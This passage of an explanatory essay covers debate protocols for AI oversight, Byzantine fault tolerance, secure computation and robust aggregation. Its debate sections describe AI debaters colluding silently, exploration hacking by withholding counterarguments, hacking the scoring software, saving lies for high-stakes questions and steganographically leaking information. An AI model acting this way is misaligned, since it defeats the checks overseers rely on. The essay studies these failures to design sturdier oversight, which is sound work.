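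3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the protocol works out what it implies for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats with larger payments. At the bottom level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

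Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater knows which it is. Bob can reply that exactly one is false and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being false. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. The subclaim she picks next is probably true, and Bob gave it a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the next error the same way, the gap shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

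Completeness, one half of the main theorem, means that an honest Alice can win. If she knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up, and the claims split in a stable way, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) no matter what Bob does. The number of levels is d, and ρ measures how sensitive the claims are to errors in their subclaims.

Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can gain. For each of her strategies, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average, while an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about 1/512.

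A claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the whole claim has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. With twelve studies, eight are favourable, and if two of those eight, chosen at random, are wrong, there is no longer a majority. Each favourable study then has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the majority is always lost, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is more fragile. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, the conclusion always fails, although each step has only a one in ten chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. Mathematical proofs tend to have this structure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with machine-checkable proofs.

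If Alice can't find a stable way to split a true claim, Bob can defeat her by setting many probabilities slightly too low. The protocol then rejects a true argument, but soundness does not depend on stability, so a false argument still loses on average. If a decision-maker treats a rejected argument as no answer, this failure stalls the decision.

The theorem helps Bob less than it may seem to. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Yet the protocol improves most on ordinary splitting when q is much larger than ρ, which favours many subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it. An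 earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version fixes by changing the definition of stability.

### The debaters must not collude

Two copies of one model could easily fail from a common cause. Irving and colleagues still prefer them, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and using the same model on both sides is the easiest way to match their strength. They also consider letting each copy read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of the judge.

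Debate's protection against collusion is its zero-sum reward. Because the total is fixed, two debaters who agree to go easy on each other cannot both gain, even over a long series of debates. A well-meant change to the reward can remove this protection. For example, if training rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, they could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. A debater could also hack the scoring software so that both sides win forever.

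Zero-sum rewards deter collusion only between debaters that are trying to win. Two copies of a model with some other aim might both choose not to mention a flaw and accept that each will lose half the debates.

In the preliminary draft *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how a designer could reward AI agents whose aims are unknown. In one example, the designer wants each agent's action to match the true state of the world, but each agent prefers an action that differs from it by the agent's own bias. The designer couples the rewards, so that what one agent gains by changing its action depends on what the other does. This reveals the biases and makes the agents compete to deliver what the designer wants, and the outcome comes close to the best one for the designer.

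The result requires the biases to lie on a known low-dimensional manifold. Roughly, the designer does not need to know how large the biases are but must know how they are related, for instance that one is always twice the other. One might expect two copies of a model to have equal biases, which seems to be such a relation. But the theory treats the agents as separate players with separate payoffs, so it is less clear what it implies for copies that pursue a single aim together.

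In another of their examples, the designer scores each agent on its reports about the others. If the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome this way, provided that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues regard this as a benchmark.

### Training has to find the winning strategy

Even if honesty is the winning strategy, training may not find it or stick to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, stop encountering lies, and forget how to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a collection of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to.

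*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) turns these conditions into claims that a developer would have to defend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

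| Claim | Main support it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has come close to the best strategies for both debaters | Evidence that the debaters are not holding back winning arguments |
| With such strategies, the system errs on at most a small share of questions | A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judgements that reliably reward correct answers |
| The error rate does not drift upward in use | Continued training during deployment |
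| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | A setting in which a few bad decisions do little damage |

The first claim is the hardest to support. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. If two copies of the model both do this, they have in effect colluded without exchanging a message.

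One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees and that nobody can currently make a strong safety case from their sketch. The sketch also relied on an early form of prover-estimator debate that predates the correction to the stability condition. Experiments up to 2025 offered limited support for debate, since it helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

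The last claim in the table restricts what the agent may do. In the sketch, one copy of the system only answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back a report, and then the developers reset the machines, erasing everything else. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. The limits are needed because the argument bounds only how often the system errs, so an agent could save its lies for the most important questions, like the eight patient liars under the halving algorithm.

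### Winning honestly while conveying something else

All these conditions are meant to make the verdict correct. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater still has considerable freedom when it is. Many true arguments may lead to the correct verdict, and the debater chooses which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a debate about whether a program is safe, a debater could win with true statements chosen to give the judge a poor opinion of a competitor's software.

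Their formal result concerns the doubly-efficient protocol for computations that involve chance. Alice has to report probabilities, and the protocol tolerates small inaccuracies. She can therefore shade her reports up or down depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question, and if the shading is small enough, it does not affect the outcome of the debate. The information each round reveals about that fact grows with the square of the shading, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If Alice halves the shading to be safer, each round reveals a quarter as much, but a debate four times as long can reveal the same total.

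The proof is narrower than the general worry because it depends on tolerated inaccuracies and does not model a choice among statements that are all exactly true. It also concerns what an observer could in principle learn from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices anything or changes their mind. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob also check, over a sliding window of recent rounds, whether Alice's deviations persist. This reduces her leeway and gives the judge more work, but it does not guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing beyond the verdict.

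## Honest majorities and the one-third bound: where the thresholds come from

The halving algorithm relies on feedback, and debate relies on arguments that a judge can check. A decision-maker who has neither, and gets only a yes or a no from each advisor, can do little more than count votes. The number of corrupt advisors that vote counting can tolerate depends on whether honest advisors make mistakes, and on whether the advisors all report to one trusted person or must agree among themselves.

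### One collector and two equal camps

Suppose first that the advisors report to one trusted collector and that honest advisors always know the right answer. If f advisors are corrupt, a pool of 2f + 1 is enough, because the f + 1 honest ones outvote them.

If half the advisors are corrupt, no rule for combining their reports can reliably give the right answer. Suppose four of eight advisors call a program safe and four call it unsafe. The collector would receive the same reports if the program were safe and the first four were honest, or if it were unsafe and the other four were honest. Any fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, and tossing a coin gives the wrong answer half the time. Further questioning doesn't help if the corrupt advisors answer exactly as honest ones would in the opposite case. The collector needs information from elsewhere, such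 as the faulty line of code or a record of past answers.

### Advisors who test one another

The collector could try to learn more by having the advisors examine each other. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966; journal version 1967) studied this idea for computers built from units that can test other units. In their model, a working unit always gives the correct verdict, while a faulty unit may give either verdict. The collector has to work out from all the verdicts which units are faulty.

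The limit is again 2f + 1 advisors, of whom at most f are corrupt. Suppose each of nine advisors tests all the others, and at most four are corrupt. The collector looks for a ring of at least five advisors in which each one passes the next. If any member of the ring is honest, the advisor it passed is honest too, and so on around the ring. The members are therefore all honest or all corrupt. Five advisors can't all be corrupt, so they are all honest, and their verdicts on the other advisors are correct. Such a ring always exists because the honest advisors form one. The method fails with four corrupt advisors out of eight, because each group of four can pass its own members and fail the other four, and the collector can't tell which group is honest.

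Preparata and colleagues also worked out how many tests this takes. At least f others must test each advisor. If only three advisors test another and all three are corrupt, the collector has no reliable verdict on the one they tested. Nine advisors can sit in a circle and each test the next four, which takes 36 of the 72 possible tests. If the collector instead finds one corrupt advisor at a time, replacing it and starting again, 15 tests are enough to find the first.

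The model also requires that honest testers never err and that corrupt advisors never pass an honest test. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), by Camargo and others, later relaxed the first assumption by allowing correct units to make mistakes when they test. The second assumption is plausible for a broken circuit but much less so for a bribed expert.

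### When honest advisors can be wrong

The earlier example of nine independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time shows how honest mistakes weaken a majority vote. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisors from nine. The majority is right if k is at least five.

| Advisors who are right | Chance |
|---|---|
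| 5 | 25.1% |
| 6 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 16.1% |
| 8 | 6.0% |
| 9 | 1.0% |
| 5 or more | 73.3% |

Now suppose two of the nine always vote for the wrong answer. The right answer still needs five votes, but they must all come from the seven honest advisors. The chance that five, six or seven of the seven are right is 26.1% + 13.1% + 2.8% = 42.0%.

The two liars change the result when the honest vote is close. Voting alone, the seven honest advisors would have a correct majority 71.0% of the time. But in 29.0% of all votes they would win by only four to three, and the liars' two votes reverse those results, which again leaves the majority correct 42.0% of the time. Even one liar among the nine reduces the majority's accuracy to 59.4%, slightly worse than asking a single honest advisor.

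A larger pool makes this worse if the share of liars stays the same. With 22 liars among 99 advisors, the majority is right about 22% of the time, and with 222 among 999, less than 1% of the time. In a large pool, the share of right votes is close to the honest share multiplied by the honest advisors' accuracy p, and this product has to exceed one half. The corrupt share therefore has to stay below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 44% if honest advisors are right 90% of the time, 33% if they are right 75% of the time, and 17% if they are right 60% of the time. (The 33% here has nothing to do with the one-third bound below.)

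Guo and Kong also measure how much worse the best rule does, in the worst case, than someone who knows which experts are truthful and how their errors are related. They find that this gap depends on the share of corrupt experts and not on the total number of experts, so adding experts doesn't narrow it if the share stays the same. This holds only when the corrupt share is below a limit, which depends on how informative the truthful reports are. If the experts give numerical scores instead of votes, the limit also depends on how the collector combines the scores.

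### Three generals

All of this assumes a collector whom everyone trusts. Without one, the advisors have to cope with Byzantine faults as they exchange messages.

The engineers who designed SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft, ran into this problem in the 1970s. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit that the early design "naively assumed" simple majority votes would be enough. They proved that N processors can tolerate f faulty ones only if N ≥ 3f + 1.

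*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the result with a story about an army. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can also talk to each other. One of the three may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who made this up, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 hears the same words in both cases, so he has to attack in both. If the commander is the traitor, though, Lieutenant 2 is loyal. He heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he has to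 retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, so no procedure can work.

Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be suspicious of such informal arguments, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in the 1980 paper. It allows any number of rounds of messages, so the generals can't solve the problem by exchanging more messages.

The same argument covers larger groups. Suppose nine generals had a procedure that could cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it, each playing three of the nine. A single traitor among them would control only three parts, which the procedure can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is the same for rough agreement, where the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

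### Why one more advisor is enough

Four advisors can tolerate one liar by using two rounds of messages. Each advisor first tells the other three its answer, and then each passes on what it heard. Every advisor then has three reports of each colleague's answer, one direct and two relayed, and accepts the majority answer, or a default value if all three differ. If the colleague is honest, the direct report and the one relayed by the other honest advisor are both true, so they form a majority. If the colleague is the liar, the other three are all honest and accurately pass on what it told them, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

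Larger pools need f + 1 rounds and many more messages. The procedure in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* takes 3,600 messages to let nine advisors learn each other's answers when two of them are liars.

The proof by Pease and colleagues also shows where the factor of three comes from. Suppose there are nine advisors, two of whom are liars, and an advisor accepts a value only if a large enough group supports it. Any two groups of six share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest and would not support two different values. The seven honest advisors can form a group of six without the liars' help. With three liars, two groups must share at least four members to guarantee that one of them is honest. That requires groups of seven, which the six honest advisors cannot form on their own.

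This limit doesn't apply when there is a single trusted collector, so five honest advisors out of nine are then enough instead of seven. A group of AI agents could also avoid the limit by posting all their messages to one log that shows everyone the same text, but then they have to trust whoever runs the log. Lamport and colleagues consider a hardware version of this idea, in which all processors read an input from the same wire. They point out that a faulty device can send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

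Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, and that neither plan could then be called bad. This is reasonable for a choice between two defensible battle plans, but not for a question with a right answer, such as whether a program is safe, because the two liars above reversed exactly the votes on which the honest advisors were narrowly split.

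### What signatures change

The three-generals argument works because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Suppose everyone signs their messages, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and anyone can check it. The lieutenant can no longer invent an order. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that he is the traitor, and follow a rule they fixed beforehand, such as retreating.

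Lamport and colleagues extend this method to any number of traitors. The main difficulty is timing, since a traitor could show a second signed order to just one general when it is too late to warn the others. *How to Achieve 99% Fault Tolerant Consensus* (Buterin, 2021) describes the solution in terms of deadlines. If a message takes at most D seconds to arrive, a participant accepts a message with k signatures only during the first k × D seconds. It then adds its own signature and passes the message on, which gives the others another D seconds to receive it. Anything one honest participant accepts therefore reaches all the other honest ones in time for them to accept it.

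In Buterin's example, 512 randomly chosen participants run this procedure with D set to 8 seconds, which takes over an hour. Even if only 5% of the population is honest, the chance that none of the 512 is honest is about four in a trillion. But outsiders who care about the result have to watch the whole process live. People who download the messages afterwards can't tell which ones arrived on time, so for them the limit goes back to one half.

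Signatures solve the problem of passing on one sender's message, but agreeing on the participants' own answers is harder. A natural requirement is that if all honest participants start with the same answer, they also end with it. Suppose eight honest advisors sign their answers, four yes and four no. The four who said yes can't rule out that the other four are corrupt, so they must settle on yes. For the same reason, the other four must settle on no, and the group doesn't agree. The signatures are all genuine, but they prove only who gave each answer, not whether it is true. Lamport's later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* gives 2f + 1 participants as enough with signatures.

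### Computing on private answers

Secure computation is a set of methods that let participants calculate a joint result without revealing their individual inputs to anyone else. For example, nine companies could count how many of them use a component with a security hole without any company having to admit that it does. The thresholds of one half and one third appear here too.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, use a method of splitting secrets due to Shamir. To share the number 5 among three participants, its owner picks a random straight line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives each participant one point on it. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the shares are 8, 11 and 14. One share reveals nothing, because lines through it can start from any number, but two shares fix the line and hence the secret.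 To protect a secret from t participants who pool their shares, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree t, which takes t + 1 shares to determine. (The real method uses arithmetic in a finite field, where a share really does reveal nothing.)

Participants can add two secrets by adding their shares, but multiplying them requires an honest majority. If the second secret is 2, shared with the line 2 + x, multiplying that line by the first, 5 + 3x, gives 10 + 11x + 3x². Recovering the 10 takes three participants, because it takes three points to determine a curve of degree 2. In general, the product of two polynomials of degree t has degree 2t, so recovering the result takes 2t + 1 shares. Participants who follow the rules can therefore compute any function while up to t of them snoop, provided that t < N/2. Ben-Or and colleagues show that this is the limit, since two people can't find out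 whether at least one of them holds a 1 without one of them leaking some information.

If corrupt participants can also hand in false shares, the limit drops to t < N/3. Suppose four participants should hold 8, 11, 14 and 17, but the last one reports 20. Only one straight line passes through three of the four points, so the others can spot the false share and ignore it. If there are only three participants and they report 8, 11 and 20, each pair of points fits a different line, so any of the three could be the liar.

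This limit applies if the participants demand a result that is never wrong and do not rely on cryptography. Even a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone, doesn't remove it on its own. Rabin and Ben-Or (1989) tolerated any corrupt minority by using broadcast and accepting a small probability of error. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* reports that one part of their protocol, previously believed secure against an adaptive attacker, is not, and replaces it with a more efficient version that is secure. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* also reaches the limit of one half with broadcast and without unproven cryptographic assumptions.

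In *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had already reached the one-half threshold in a different way, by assuming that attackers have limited computing power and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

None of these protocols can make a participant enter a true input. They can check that a vote is a yes or a no, and that nobody changes it later, but a company can still falsely claim that it doesn't use the faulty component. In a secure vote among advisors, an honest majority protects the count, but whether the winning answer is right still depends on how accurate the honest advisors are.

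### Quitting early

If half or more of the participants are corrupt, they can also spoil the result by leaving. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin by telephone. Each contributes a secret random bit, and the two bits together decide the result. Because they take turns sending messages, one of them learns the result first. If Bob learns it first and wants heads, he can hang up whenever the result is tails. Alice can then give up, so the protocol stalls, or toss a coin of her own, which raises the overall chance of heads to 75%.

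Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol completely avoids this problem. At every stage, each party has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other party quit. The two fallback bits are independent before the first message but must match by the end. So at some point, one party can partly predict the bit the other will output from its own fallback bit. That party can then bias the result by quitting immediately if its own bit is unfavourable and one round later if it is favourable. If honest parties always end with the same bit after r rounds, some cheating strategy of this kind shifts the probability of an outcome by at least 1/(8r + 2). For 100 rounds, this is about an eighth of a percentage point.

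More rounds therefore reduce the unfairness but never eliminate it. Cleve describes a protocol in which the parties toss many coins and take the majority. Quitting affects at most one toss, and the possible bias over r rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for more than two decades the best known protocols had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of corrupt parties.

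Cleve extends the proof to larger groups by dividing them into two halves and treating each half as one party. An honest majority can avoid the problem by splitting every contribution into shares beforehand, so that the remaining parties can reconstruct what a quitter withholds. In the debate protocols, the judge can avoid it by collecting both random numbers before revealing either, and by ruling against a debater who refuses to send one.

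The table lists the threshold for each setting and the number of corrupt advisors a pool of nine can tolerate. The rows on signed messages assume a known limit on delays.

| Setting | Pool needed for f corrupt advisors | Corrupt advisors allowed among nine | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted collector, honest advisors always right | 2f + 1 | 4 | Two equal camps look the same whichever is honest |
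| Advisors test each other, honest tests always right | 2f + 1 | 4 | Each half can pass its own members and fail the others |
| One trusted collector, honest advisors right 60% of the time | More than 6f, in large pools | 1 | Liars reverse close votes |
| Agreement by unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 2 | A liar can tell each listener a different story |
| Passing on one sender's signed message | Any size | Any number | Two conflicting signed messages expose the sender |
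| Agreement on participants' own signed answers | 2f + 1 | 4 | A signature doesn't show that an answer is true |
| Secure computation, corrupt participants only snoop | 2f + 1 | 4 | Multiplying two secrets doubles the shares needed |
| Secure computation, arbitrary behaviour, no errors and no cryptography | 3f + 1 | 2 | Honest participants have to outnumber false shares by more than two to one |
| The same with broadcast and a tiny chance of error, or with cryptography | 2f + 1 | 4 | Half the participants can still quit once they know the result |
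| Fair coin toss without a trusted party | 2f + 1 | 4 | Whoever learns the result first can quit |

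## Breakdown points: how many corrupt scores an aggregate can bear

Many advisors report a number instead of a yes or a no, such as the percentage risk that a program has a security hole. Unlike a corrupt vote, which counts only once, a corrupt number can be as large as the advisor likes. Statisticians measure how well a rule withstands such reports by its breakdown point, the smallest share of reports that can move the result without limit when replaced with arbitrary numbers. If that takes at least k of N reports, the breakdown point is k/N. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and Donoho and Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) restates their definition.

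Some texts, such as the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupt reports a rule can withstand. Under this definition, the median of nine reports has a breakdown point of 4/9 instead of 5/9.

### Why a mean breaks at one and a median at half

One corrupt advisor can break a mean. If eight honest reports add up to 116, a ninth advisor can make the mean any value t by reporting 9t − 116. To make it 50, that advisor reports 334. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that fixed weights do not help, since an advisor whose report counts for little can exaggerate more.

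The median of nine reports is the fifth in order of size. If four advisors are corrupt, the median can't be higher than all five honest reports, because only four reports come before it. It also can't be lower than all five, because only four come after it, so it stays within the honest range. But if five advisors are corrupt and all report a million, the median is a million.

No rule that shifts with its data can do better. A rule shifts with its data if adding 10 to every report adds 10 to the result, as with the mean and the median. Suppose such a rule could withstand four corrupt advisors out of eight, meaning they could never move the result by more than, say, 20 points. If all eight advisors were honest, their reports would give 14, but the last four each add 1,000 to theirs. If those four are corrupt, the result must be within 20 points of 14. But the collector would receive the same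 eight numbers if every honest report were 1,000 higher and the first four advisors had each subtracted 1,000. The result would then have to be within 20 points of 1,014, and no number satisfies both conditions.

This is the problem of the two equal camps again, with numbers instead of votes. Rules of this kind therefore have a breakdown point of at most ⌊(N + 1)/2⌋/N, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is 4/8 for eight advisors and 5/9 for nine. The median reaches this limit, and so do many rules that cap each report's influence, as *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proved. A decision-maker who also has some trusted data can get past one half, because the data can show which camp is right.

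The limit describes the worst case. Davies and Gather point out that the corrupt half has to copy the honest half's numbers exactly, apart from the shift. If the copy is slightly off, a rule that does not break down is easy to construct.

### Nine estimates of one risk

Suppose nine honest advisors estimate a risk at 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 18 percent. The mean and the median are both 14 percent. The advisors then turn corrupt one by one, starting with the lowest estimate, and each reports 100 percent. The table includes a trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the other five.

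| Advisors who switch to 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 17 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 50.2 | 18 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 67 | 100 |

The trimmed mean breaks at the third corrupt report, because it drops only the two highest. The median doesn't break until the fifth, but by then it has risen from 14 to 18. An aggregate can therefore be badly biased well before it breaks. If a company releases its program only when the estimated risk is below 15%, a single corrupt advisor can block the release under any of the three rules.

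About half of the median's rise to 18 comes from the loss of the four lowest honest estimates. The five remaining honest advisors report 14 to 18, averaging 16. The false reports account for the other two points.

The median is also less accurate than the mean when every advisor is honest. In a large pool with normally distributed errors, its variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so a median of about 157 advisors' scores is as accurate as a mean of 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to AI monitors that watch for a warning signal, and finds that switching from the mean to the median multiplies the expected detection delay by the same factor.

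### Hiding inside honest disagreement

If the four corrupt advisors had all reported 18.5 instead of 100, the median would still have been 18, and no report would have looked out of place. Trimming has the same weakness. If a trimmed mean drops at least as many reports at each end as there are corrupt advisors, every corrupt report that remains lies within the range of the honest reports, according to a lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026). Anand and Pappas warned of this kind of attack on the filter they gave their AI agents.

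The damage corrupt advisors can do therefore depends on how much the honest advisors disagree. If the nine honest estimates had ranged from 13.6 to 14.4, four corrupt advisors could have raised the median no higher than 14.4.

No rule can remove this bias entirely. Suppose five advisors report 10, four report 20, and up to four may be corrupt. If the five who reported 10 are the honest ones, they don't disagree at all, so a rule that limits its error to some multiple of honest disagreement must answer 10. But the honest advisors may be the four who reported 20 and one who reported 10. Their mean is 18 and their standard deviation is 4, so an answer of 10 is wrong by two standard deviations. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give the general limit in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. With f corrupt advisors out of N, the worst-case squared error of any rule is at least f/(N − 2f) times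 the variance of the honest reports. For nine advisors, the worst-case error is at least about 0.4 standard deviations with one corrupt advisor, 0.6 with two, 1 with three and 2 with four.

As with votes, a larger pool doesn't help if the corrupt share stays the same. Suppose 20% of the advisors in a large pool are corrupt and all report very high numbers. The median then lies above 62.5% of the honest reports, because 62.5% of 80% is half the pool. If the honest reports follow a normal distribution, the median is about a third of a standard deviation too high, and with 40% corrupt, almost a full standard deviation.

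### Scores on several criteria

Advisors often score several things at once, such as the accuracy, clarity and safety of an answer. The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each criterion, but these medians may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose nine advisors each divide 100% among three possible causes of a failure, and each cause gets the full 100% from a different group of three advisors. The median for every cause is then 0%, so the medians add up to 0% instead of 100%.

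The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, gives each cause a third in this example. It also has a breakdown point of one half, but *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves that corrupt reports can pull it outside the region the honest reports span. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) bounds its distance from the honest mean at 2(1 + f/(N − 2f)) times the honest reports' average distance from that mean. With nine advisors, this multiple is 2.8 if two are corrupt and 10 if four are, so the guarantee is weak just below the breakdown point.

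The geometric median can also change if someone rescales one criterion, for example from dollars to cents. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) studies rules that don't depend on such choices. Its generalisation of the median has a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1) for d criteria, which is only 1/6 for five criteria. The breakdown point can reach 1/3 if the data are symmetric. Various rules that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(d + 1).

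*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared the geometric median with the mean for panels of AI judges that score answers on four or five attributes. Even without an attacker, a judge's output is sometimes malformed, and the software may then record zeros for every attribute. This happened with 33% of the smallest judge's scores on one set of multilingual prompts, though the average over 13 judges was 3.4% on one benchmark and 0.6% on another. The researchers also replaced up to half of the scores with false ones. When the false scores were wrong in different directions on different attributes, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the mean. When the false scores could take extreme values, it did better by orders of magnitude, but most of those values lay so far outside the scoring scale that a simple range check would have caught them. When the scores contained only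 random noise, the mean was better.

### Krum and errors that grow with dimension

Blanchard and colleagues studied a case with many more dimensions, in which many machines train one AI model together. Each machine sends a server a proposed correction to the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, and the server combines the corrections.

Two corrupt machines can defeat a rule that selects the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In one dimension, suppose the seven honest reports are 10 through 16. One corrupt machine reports 1,000, which pulls the mean far from the honest reports, and the other reports 136.4, which is about the mean of all nine reports. The report closest to the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so the rule selects 136.4.

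Their own rule, Krum, adds up each report's squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, ignoring more distant reports, and selects the report with the smallest total. With nine reports and f = 3, it counts four neighbours. If three corrupt machines all report 100, each has only two corrupt neighbours, so the other two must be honest and far away. With f = 4, Krum counts only three neighbours, so four corrupt machines that all report 100 each have a total of zero, and Krum selects 100. Krum therefore requires N ≥ 2f + 3, so a pool of nine can tolerate three corrupt machines, one fewer than with a median.

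*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) still gives this condition, but Bareilles and colleagues prove that a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour needs only N > 2f. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant, which practitioners often prefer, averages several of the reports with the lowest totals. With two corrupt machines among nine, the bounds limit the error to about 2.9 standard deviations of the honest reports for Krum, and 2.2 for MultiKrum when it averages seven reports.

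Corrupt machines can also influence Krum more by reporting a plausible value than an extreme one. If six honest reports run from 13 to 18 and three corrupt machines report 100, Krum selects 15 or 16. If the corrupt machines report 18 instead, they form the tightest cluster with the honest machine that reported 18, and Krum selects 18.

When reports cover more criteria, a corrupt report can be farther off on one of them without its overall distance standing out. Suppose honest reports are typically off by 1 on each of 100 criteria. Their straight-line distance from the truth is then about √100, or 10. A corrupt report that is perfect on 99 criteria and off by 10 on the last is no farther from the truth, and no farther from the honest reports than they are from one another. With a million criteria, it could be off by 1,000 on one of them.

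A coordinate-wise median prevents this attack by keeping the score on each criterion within the range of the honest advisors' scores, but corrupt advisors can still push every score a little in the same direction. A bias of 0.3 on each of 100 criteria moves the result a Euclidean distance of 3. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum also weakens in proportion to the square root of the dimension. With nine machines, three of them corrupt, the guarantee applies only if the honest proposals' typical distance from the true correction is less than about one eleventh of that correction's length.

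### Rankings

Advisors may rank options instead of scoring them. The Kemeny median is the ranking that disagrees with the advisors' rankings on the fewest pairs of options, on average. No ranking can be farther from another than its exact reverse, so an attacker can't move the result arbitrarily far. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function, the smallest share of the data an attacker has to change to move the result by a given amount. In one of their examples, with four options, changing less than 5% of the data can reverse at least three of the six pairs in the result.

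A majority preference is easiest to corrupt when the vote is nearly tied. If 51 of 100 advisors prefer C to D, two of them can reverse the result by changing sides. Goibert and colleagues see the same mechanism in fake reviews that lift a product just above its closest rivals. Near-ties also matter when AI companies train models on people's choices between pairs of responses.

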